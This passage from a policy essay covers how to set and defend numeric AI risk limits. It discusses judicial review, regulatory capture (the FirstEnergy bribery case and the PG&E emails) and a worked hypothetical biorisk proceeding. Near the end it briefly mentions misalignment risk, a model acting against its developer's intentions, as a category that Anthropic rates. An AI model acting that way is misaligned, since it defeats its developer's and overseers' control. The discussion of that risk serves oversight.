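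| Yearly profit | $5.3 million | $2.2 million |

Hope based its figure on the cost of rebuilding its system at current prices. The Commission used the original cost and called the rebuilding estimate "too conjectural and illusory". An appeals court sided with Hope, holding that the rate base should reflect the property's present value. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the reasoning was circular. A gas company's value depends on its earnings, which depend on its rates.

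Besides looking at the result, the Supreme Court required the challenger to show convincingly that the order was unjust. The law also made the Commission's findings of fact conclusive if substantial evidence supported them. Regulators later stopped setting some gas prices company by company and set maximum rates for whole producing areas. The Court upheld these area rates in the *Permian Basin Area Rate Cases* (1968). That precedent could help an agency that wants one limit for all AI developers.

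Courts would find it harder to judge an AI threshold by its results. A court can see whether a gas company still makes a profit and attracts investors. It could see what a risk limit costs a developer, but not whether the limit had reduced a 1-in-1,000 danger to 1 in 10,000. Judges would probably focus more on the agency's reasoning. Courts have faulted agencies' reasoning before, for example when they sent back the telephone offset and the streaming royalties.

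### What changed in 2024

For 40 years, the *Chevron* doctrine also required federal courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024). Courts must now "exercise their independent judgment" about whether an agency has acted within its authority (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024), but they must still respect a power that Congress has lawfully given to an agency.

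*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the law ambiguous and upheld the department under *Chevron*. Today a court would decide for itself which definition fit the law better, unless it found that Congress had given the department power to define the term.

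The change is narrower than it may sound. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out, courts must still give significant deference to agencies' findings of fact and discretionary decisions. For a federal AI limit, the treatment would depend on what the developer challenged:

| Developer's argument | Likely review in federal court |
|---|---|
| The law does not cover models used only internally | The court interprets the law itself |
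| The agency measured the failure rate wrongly | The court defers if the evidence supports the finding |
| The limit should be 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000 | The court defers if the law gives the agency this choice and the agency explains it |

State agencies answer mainly to their own courts, which may follow different rules.

Congress could protect a limit by explicitly telling an agency to define the regulated models, set the limit and update both. If the statute mentioned only training computation, the agency might be unable to switch to a better measure later. But a very broad grant of power is also legally risky, because Congress has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. That test has been easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on such grounds, both in 1935. Some commentators expect it to become stricter. Under the newer major questions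 doctrine, courts also look for clear authorization when an agency claims power over an issue of great economic and political importance, which a limit on frontier AI might well be.

### A record that could survive

The agency should assemble its defense before anyone sues. Its record should contain the test results it relied on, the code that turned them into a risk estimate, and the strongest evidence on the other side. For every important assumption, the agency should apply the same standard to each party's evidence and explain in its decision why it accepted one party's and rejected another's.

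Where nobody can observe the risk, the agency should say so and explain why it chose the limit anyway. The limit will be easier to defend in court if the agency describes it as a cautious choice that Congress authorized, because a court may defer to such a choice. If the agency presents a guess as a measurement, a developer's lawyers can disprove the claimed precision.

The agency should keep a separate record for each penalty, identifying the decision that broke the rule, what the developer knew at the time, and how the agency calculated the amount. The record should also compare the penalty with earlier ones, so that a developer can't easily portray it as arbitrary.

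Finally, the law should specify what happens if a court rejects a new limit. Otherwise, a developer could win because of a gap in the agency's explanation and then face no limit. Keeping the previous limit in force while the agency corrects its explanation would make lawsuits less useful for delay.

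## Keeping regulated firms from steering the regulator

An agency can have careful rules for evidence, hearings and penalties and still side with the firms it regulates. In 2021 FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who became the state's chief utility regulator. Most influence is less blatant and much harder to prove.

### How regulators come to side with firms

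Bribery is the crudest form of regulatory capture. A regulator may also go easy on a company because she hopes to work there later. She may depend on the company for facts and never learn the ones that would hurt it. Or, after years of meeting the same managers, she may come to see the industry's problems as they do, which the legal scholar James Kwak called "cultural capture". Neither relying on a company's facts nor sharing its outlook requires anyone to be dishonest, so ethics laws do little to prevent them.

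In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want. As in rate cases, the companies have enough at stake to pay for influence, while each household loses too little to fight back. Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have rules that keep out rivals than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that want a share. He tested this on American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railroads had less to fear from trucks because they carried freight over long distances.

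The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that politicians also want consumers' votes, so they rarely give an industry everything it asks for. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 although many of the companies wanted to keep the old rules, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that claims of regulatory capture needed stronger proof, because a rule that pleases an industry might also be good for the public. In 2013 he proposed that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that the industry tried to move policy away from it, and show that policy moved as a result. The high returns that American utility commissions approve are not enough to meet this test. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis list capture as one possible cause of those returns, along with political concerns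 and commissions' lack of money and financial expertise, but they can't say how much each contributes.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, defines the term broadly as any influence of special interests on government, and narrowly as monopolies' manipulation of the agencies that are supposed to control them. The review had more theory than evidence to draw on. In one theory, Laffont and Tirole extend their work on hidden costs to include a dishonest official. If the official finds proof that the gas company in the earlier example is overstating its costs to make $20 million, the company could offer the official up to that amount to withhold the proof. The government can reward officials for reporting such proof, or it can reduce what the company gains from secrecy.

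The amounts would be larger in AI. If a model would earn $5 billion a year, a finding that delays its release by three months costs the developer $1.25 billion. An AI agency should therefore avoid leaving such a finding to one official.

### FirstEnergy and the Ohio commission

On December 18, 2018, FirstEnergy's chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, had dinner with Ohio's governor-elect, Mike DeWine, and his running mate, Jon Husted. Prosecutors say Jones and Dowling then drove to the home of Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, and planned a $4.3 million bribe (Signal Ohio, 2026). FirstEnergy sent Randazzo the money in January 2019. Less than three weeks later, DeWine appointed him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio.

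FirstEnergy also wanted the legislature to rescue two nuclear plants that belonged to a bankrupt subsidiary. The company secretly provided about $60 million to a political operation run by Larry Householder, a state legislator. ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme* reports that, according to federal prosecutors, the money helped elect Householder's allies in 2018 and make him speaker of the Ohio House. The money then helped pass House Bill 6 in July 2019 and paid for a $38 million campaign to keep a repeal off the ballot.

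Power Magazine estimated that the bill was worth about $150 million a year to the two plants from 2021 to 2027, or roughly $1 billion in total. Stigler expected industries to avoid subsidies because rivals would share them, but this one was only for those two plants.

Prosecutors say Randazzo helped draft and advance the bill while chairing the commission. The commission also helped FirstEnergy directly in November 2019, when it dropped a requirement that the company's Ohio utilities file a rate case in 2024 that could have lowered their prices.

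In July 2021 FirstEnergy signed an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. According to *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, the company acknowledged that the official who received the $4.3 million had used his position to help it in return. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $230 million, half of it to a program that helps Ohioans with their utility bills, and could not recover the money from customers.

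FirstEnergy's penalty was less than a quarter of the planned nuclear subsidies. According to the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, 2021), the amount reflected a discount for cooperation and the difficulty of valuing some of the official favors. FirstEnergy also had to state publicly that it had used nonprofit groups to hide payments because the law did not require those groups to name their donors. The legislature repealed the subsidies in 2021, before customers had paid them.

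Householder is serving 20 years in prison. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court left his conviction in place, according to an Ohio Democrats press release, *Jon Husted Remains at Center of Largest Bribery Scandal in Ohio History* (Wen, 2026). Randazzo died by suicide in 2024 while facing state and federal charges.

Jones and Dowling, whom FirstEnergy fired in 2020, deny wrongdoing. Their state trial ended in March 2026 when the jury could not agree on a verdict. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that one sticking point was whether Randazzo was a public official when he received the money. Husted had testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing someone else for the job at the time. The state's attorney general said 10 of the 12 jurors had favored conviction, according to News from the States.

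In June a grand jury indicted the two men again. *Former FirstEnergy Executives Reindicted on Public Corruption Charges* (Ohio Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 22 counts, 14 of which accuse Dowling of tampering with records. In July a new attorney general, Andy Wilson, expected the retrial to start in the fall, according to *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026). The separate federal case, filed in January 2025, had no trial date when the new state charges came. No jury had decided whether the two executives arranged a bribe, more than seven years after the payment and five years after the company's admission.

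An AI agency should not rely on the criminal courts to find such payments in time. It could make each nominee disclose several years of income, separately require developers to report payments to nominees, officials and the political groups they fund, and compare the two sets of disclosures. To hide a payment to a nominee, both sides would then have to make false statements, though people willing to pay bribes may also be willing to lie.

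### PG&E's private messages

In September 2014, four years after the San Bruno explosion, PG&E disclosed that its executives had privately lobbied California Public Utilities Commission officials over which judge would hear a gas rate case. The commission's rules prohibited such contacts. PG&E dismissed three executives, and in January 2015 it released about 65,000 emails it had exchanged with the commission.

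The emails showed that PG&E's head of regulatory relations was friendly with Michael Peevey, the commission's president. Peevey had been president of Southern California Edison, another utility the commission regulates. He left the commission when his term ended in December 2014. In 2018 the commission approved a settlement in which PG&E accepted $97.5 million in penalties for improper contacts.

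The emails show that PG&E tried to influence the commission, but not what the commission would have decided without them. In April 2015, under a new president, the commission imposed a record $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E for San Bruno. Even if the private contacts never changed a price, they were unfair to consumer advocates, who had no chance to hear and answer PG&E's arguments.

An AI agency can't ban all private contact, because its engineers will need to talk to developers often, sometimes about a dangerous flaw that nobody should publicize yet. But it could log every contact and publish the log within a few days, with sensitive details removed. Anything about a pending limit or penalty should go through the hearing, where the other side can respond.

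### What studies of remedies found

In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued that people voting for governor care mostly about issues such as schools and taxes, so a governor can appoint commissioners who please the utilities without losing many votes. When voters elect commissioners directly, electricity prices are the main issue. Using American data from 1960 to 1997, Besley and Coate found that states with elected commissioners had lower residential electricity prices.

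States that elect commissioners may differ in other ways that affect prices. Formby, Mishra and Thistle also found in 1995 that utilities in these states had lower bond ratings, a sign that lenders considered them riskier. The case for electing regulators seems weaker for AI, since voters see their electricity bill every month but can't see a small change in the risk of a disaster. Developers might also finance candidates' campaigns.

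Laws that restrict regulators from moving to industry seem to have drawbacks too. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012), Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared utility commissioners across states and over time. Commissioners covered by these laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterward, as intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether future jobs influence officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers found that those who later joined firms defending companies had, if anything, won tougher results. A lawyer may impress future employers by doing the job well, while an examiner can favor a future employer with little chance of being noticed.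 An AI official who interprets ambiguous test results is probably closer to the examiner, so the agency should have a second person check those interpretations.

Training could make regulators less dependent on a company's experts. In an experiment by Shlomit Azgad-Tromer and Eric Talley (2017), training in finance moved the returns that regulatory staff chose moderately closer to what standard financial theory predicts. The result is encouraging, but choosing a return in an experiment is easier than making a real decision with a utility's lawyers in the room.

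Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

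An AI agency could copy the Gujarat experiment fairly directly by assigning evaluators, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and repeating a sample of their tests. It would have fewer evaluators to choose from than Gujarat had auditors, and repeating a test is harder when only the developer can run the model. But the experiment worked by changing who paid and checked the auditors, so it didn't depend on finding unusually honest ones.

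### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which issues policymakers consider), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 were concerned about industry influence over academic research. The interviews identify ways that companies might influence policy, but they can't show how often those methods succeed.

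In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues started with 13,698 public comments from companies and others on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared groups while adjusting for comment length and for differences between proposals and between organizations.

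| Commenter | Estimated citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| University | 9.6 |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a share that was not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 organizations and individuals in this part of the study, 38 made 55 percent of all self-citations, and these included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. In a smaller comparison, 64 percent of the research that businesses cited from their own staff had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 percent for universities.

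Tran and colleagues find little sign that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also note that companies cite little evidence, which fits poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

But counting citations doesn't measure how much a regulator relies on a comment. A company could describe one confidential test and cite nothing, and the agency might find that more useful than ten published articles. The most commonly cited sources were websites, which could be anything from a blog post to a technical report. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, or what companies told officials in private. They cite earlier research that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds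 of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

Agenda-setting also affects which harms a threshold covers. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable AI risks, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on defining their own. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that companies, governments, academics and civil society groups should deliberate on such thresholds together.

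Their own report changed after this kind of consultation. The first draft, in November 2024, based its categories of intolerable risk on what malicious users could do with a model's capabilities, the main concern of company policies at the time. After a workshop and written comments, they added discrimination, economic disruption and other harms that build up gradually. The longer list isn't necessarily better, and it might distract an agency from the worst dangers. But developers working alone might never have debated whether to include those harms.

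### When strict limits protect the largest firms

Stigler's theory also suggests that large developers might want strict regulation. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on required tests. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.04 percent for one with $50 billion. If the smaller company leaves the market, the larger one gains customers. Critics suspected such a motive when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licenses for the most capable models. Later that year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of exaggerating the danger of human extinction to burden open-source competitors.

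Established companies can benefit even if nobody has captured the agency. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter modeled a regulator that approves products and learns about companies over time. Established companies can get faster approval simply because the regulator knows them better. An AI agency that had reviewed ten models from one developer would find the eleventh easier to trust than the first model from a new company.

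In 2024, however, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. If the bill had mainly protected them from competition, they would have had reason to support it. They could still prefer a weaker rule that costs them little and is hard for newcomers to meet. The agency should therefore be suspicious when the largest developers all support a requirement. But it should not reject a limit just because small developers find it harder to meet, since a model that could help someone cause a pandemic is dangerous regardless of its developer's revenue.

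The agency can reduce the burden on small developers without loosening the limit. It could run the required tests itself and charge each developer a fixed percentage of revenue. At 0.05 percent, the smaller company above would pay $250,000 and the larger one $25 million. The agency could also publish its methods and help new developers with their first filing. Exempting small developers entirely, as New York does for those with no more than $500 million in revenue, is simpler, but the rules would then not cover a dangerous model built by one of them.

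### Hiring experts without depending on developers

The people best able to judge a frontier model often work for a developer, used to, or could earn far more by joining one. *The Economic and Political Realities of Regulation* reports that before states had utility commissions, utilities outmaneuvered the politicians who negotiated with them, and some gave free service to political friends or withheld it from opponents. States created commissions partly to reduce the companies' information advantage. An AI agency that can't hire experts would be at the same disadvantage as those politicians.

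An agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would probably have too little expertise. It could instead hire former employees of developers, bar them from decisions about their old company for a few years, and require them to sell its shares. If an official earning $200,000 a year still owned $2 million of a developer's stock, a decision that raised the share price by 10 percent would be worth a full year's salary to her. American law already lets many federal officials postpone the tax on shares they have to sell to avoid a conflict of interest.

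An AI agency would need the freedom to pay more than the ordinary federal scale, which Congress already gives several financial regulators. Paying departing staff while they are banned from joining developers could also reduce the effect that Law and Long found. If 30 specialists left each year and the agency paid each $300,000 for a year, this would cost $9 million annually. Developers' fees could cover it, as long as the law fixed the fees so that no company could threaten to withhold its share.

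It is harder to keep staff from adopting a developer's outlook, because those who understand a developer best will be those who have worked with it longest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but moves them after no more than seven years. An AI agency could rotate its evaluators between developers every two or three years, though it would lose some knowledge each time. It could also have someone who has never worked with the company review each major decision. Nobody appears to have tested rotation or share sales on AI regulators, so the agency should keep records that let outsiders check whether evaluators become more lenient the longer they stay with one developer.

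## One threshold worked through from filing to revision

No agency has yet taken a numeric AI risk limit through filings, a decision and a review, so the proceeding in this section is invented. Its limit comes from a published proposal, and the two sides disagree roughly as much as real forecasters do.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, March 2024) suggested that AI companies adopt the kind of limit that other industries use for accidents with many deaths. It relied on a 2016 survey of such limits, in which the highest yearly chance that regulators would tolerate of an accident killing 1,000 people or more ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold. The Czech Republic set the strictest limit, for hazardous facilities, many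 of which may be unable to meet it.

A second survey, which Koessler and colleagues cite, puts the acceptable chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion a year. These figures are lower partly because regulators often set two levels, one they will not tolerate and another, typically 100 times lower, that they broadly accept. Some regulators also set stricter limits for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of ten deaths but only a 1-in-a-billion chance of 1,000.

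Even the loosest of these limits may be stricter than those AI companies have used. Anthropic's early policy tentatively set its highest defined danger level at the point where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing over 1,000 people is more than 1 in 100. On that estimate, AI could add 100 times as much risk as the loosest limit allows before reaching Anthropic's level. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the absolute risk that AI adds.

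Copying a number from another industry still takes judgment, because many of the surveyed limits apply to a single site or activity, while people all over the world may use the same AI model.

Current AI rules mostly don't set numeric risk thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025), but the developers choose the thresholds. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" without giving a probability.

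Anthropic's risk report that August went further by breaking misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, into factors that multiply together. But the company rated those factors in words such as "low" and "very low", as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. It also raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

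### How far apart the estimates are

Researchers have published numeric estimates for a few dangers. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. He multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would spread. He then repeated the calculation assuming that AI could coach science graduates through the lab work and help plan an attack, and that no safeguards were added. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed his work and gave their own figures.

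| Estimate | Middle value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| Righetti, with the AI help | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |
| Reviewers, with the AI help | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. Righetti's middle values imply that AI adds about 0.85 percentage points, which is 85 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

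A survey of 77 forecasters found even wider disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

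Researchers also combine estimates in different ways. Parry and colleagues report medians. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks and kept each expert's whole distribution in the final mixture, so a single very high estimate raises the average. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

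### The hypothetical filings

In the invented case, the law allows a model at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing decisively to an event that kills 1,000 or more people. "Decisively" means that the event would not have happened without the model. This limit is at the loosest end of the range in the 2016 survey. The legislature chose it because it expects large benefits from AI, and no calculation could have shown that it was the right point in that range.

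A developer applies to release a new model. A public advocate opposes it. Both agree that biological attacks account for nearly all of the risk, and the agency makes them break their estimates into the same three parts:

| Part of the estimate | Developer | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously attempts an attack with the model this year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| The attacker gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
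| The attack kills 1,000 or more and would have failed without the model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| **Yearly risk** | **2 in a million** | **2 in a thousand** |

The two sides are only ten times apart on each part, but the differences multiply to a factor of 1,000.

### The rule that decides the case

One way to combine the two filings is to take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives 6.3 in 100,000, so the model passes. With the arithmetic mean, the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, so the model exceeds the threshold by a factor of ten and fails.

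The agency could also turn the filings into a probability distribution. It would assume that the base-10 logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve with a mean of −4.2, which corresponds to a risk of 6.3 in 100,000, and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the probability would then lie within a factor of ten of that value. The agency would then pick a percentile, as New Zealand's commission does for the cost of capital.

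| Rule | Combined estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, or median of the curve | 6.3 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 67th percentile of the curve | 1.7 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Arithmetic mean of the filings | 1 in 1,000 | Fails |
| 90th percentile of the curve | 1.2 in 1,000 | Fails |

Every row uses the same two filings. If the agency picked its rule after reading them, it would in effect be picking the result, and the losing side would have good reason to say so in court. The agency in this example therefore published its rule six months earlier. It chose the 67th percentile because it judged wrongly approving a dangerous model to be about twice as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one. It also set the standard deviation at 1, a judgment based on how widely earlier experts had disagreed. With a standard deviation below about 0.45, the model would have passed at the 67th percentile too.

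As in the earlier example with ten experts, the arithmetic mean is the better choice if the agency trusts both sides equally and wants to limit expected harm. But the advocate could then block any model by filing a number above 2 in 10,000, however low the developer's estimate. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low filings instead. The developer could cut the combined figure tenfold by filing 2 in 100 million. The agency's curve has the same weakness because it is centered on the geometric mean of the filings.

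Publishing the rule early makes this kind of gaming easier, because both sides know what to aim for. The agency's defense is the three-part format. Each part needs its own evidence, and the agency can replace any figure that lacks it. As a further protection, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that nobody can steer the total.

### From a risk number to rules the agency can test

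The model's estimated risk, 1.7 in 10,000, is over the limit but less than five times the limit. The agency's published scale of responses allows general release at or below the limit, release only to approved organizations up to five times the limit, and no release above that. The developer may therefore sell the model to approved laboratories while it works on the safeguards. If the 90th-percentile estimate had been used instead, the scale would have barred any release.

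The agency can't observe a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, so it needs something else to test. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from SaferAI, recommends converting a risk limit into pairs, each consisting of a capability level and the safeguards required at that level.

Safeguards are the easiest of the three parts to measure. The agency runs 10,000 simulated attacks, each lasting as long as a determined attacker might keep trying, and 400 get through. Both sides must now use 4 percent for this part. The middle estimates for the other two parts multiply to 2 in 1,000, so the center of the curve moves to 8 in 100,000. The curve also narrows: if the three parts contributed equally and independently to the uncertainty, removing one part's uncertainty reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.82. The 67th percentile is now 1.8 in 10,000, still over the limit.

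The agency calculates that the model would meet the limit if no more than 2.2 percent of attacks succeeded, and rounds this down to 2 percent. The developer strengthens the safeguards, and in a new round of 10,000 attacks, 150 succeed, or 1.5 percent. At that rate, the 67th percentile falls to about 7 in 100,000, and the agency approves general release.

The advocate still objects. With 1.5 percent in the middle row, her estimate is 3 in 10,000, three times the limit, while the developer's is 3 in a million. Testing has reduced their disagreement from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100 but can't settle the rest. She also points out that the average of the agency's curve is about 1.8 in 10,000, because the average gives more weight to the worst possibilities. An agency that cared only about expected deaths would have refused the general release, but this one approves it because it had committed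 itself to the 67th percentile. The agency says so openly in its decision and gives her figure alongside its own.

The safeguard rule also depends on an assumption about how much the model can teach a beginner. The agency bases its capability limit on a real experiment. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete lab tasks related to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2 percent finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agency's approval remains valid as long as no more than 10 percent of novices succeed with the developer's model in a similar trial.

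That limit is another judgment, and not a very precise one. In groups of about 75 people, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is only about four people, so crossing the limit opens a review but doesn't automatically change the safeguard rule.

### Forecasts that prepare the next review

The agency also makes both sides forecast the results of the next safeguard tests and the next novice trial, and scores their forecasts. Forecasts for the real trial show why this could be useful. According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish. Superforecasters expected 16 percent, while virologists, who knew the most about the lab work, were the furthest off at 40 percent. An agency might give good forecasters more influence over later estimates, though predicting a lab trial well doesn't prove that someone can predict an epidemic.

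Before the trial, each side must also file how its risk estimate would change with different results. Otherwise it could explain away any result. After seeing Active Site's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, even though most forecasters had greatly overestimated how much the AI would help.

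Conditional forecasts can also identify triggers for an early review. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. An agency that relied on this forecast but waited for a scheduled review in 2030 would have considered the fivefold increase in estimated risk five years late.

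### One revision

Ten months after the approval, the agency repeats the novice trial with an updated version of the model. This time 25 percent of the people using it finish, compared with 5 percent of those with only the internet. The result crosses the capability limit, so the agency opens a review with a 60-day deadline and restricts the updated version to approved organizations in the meantime.

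Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters about exactly this result, and the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The developer argues that the agency should therefore multiply its own estimate by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The 67th percentile would rise from 7 in 100,000 to 1.6 in 10,000, and the safeguards would need to stop all but 0.9 percent of attacks.

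The advocate replies that the forecast covers every outbreak that people cause, including laboratory accidents that have nothing to do with AI. If AI accounted for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points and the other causes did not change, the AI part would rise to 0.5, a fivefold increase. The 67th percentile would then be 3.4 in 10,000, and no more than 0.4 percent of attacks could succeed.

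| | Developer's reading | Advocate's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI risk | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| New 67th percentile | 1.6 in 10,000 | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| Highest safeguard failure rate allowed | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The updated version is over the limit on either reading, so the arithmetic is enough to require better safeguards. It isn't enough to show how much better they must be, because nobody knows how much of the original 0.3 percent came from AI. The agency chooses 0.4 percent because it can relax a safeguard rule later but can't reverse an epidemic. It lets the developer reopen the question by producing evidence on how much of the risk comes from other causes.

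The limit itself stays at 1 in 10,000 until its own scheduled review.
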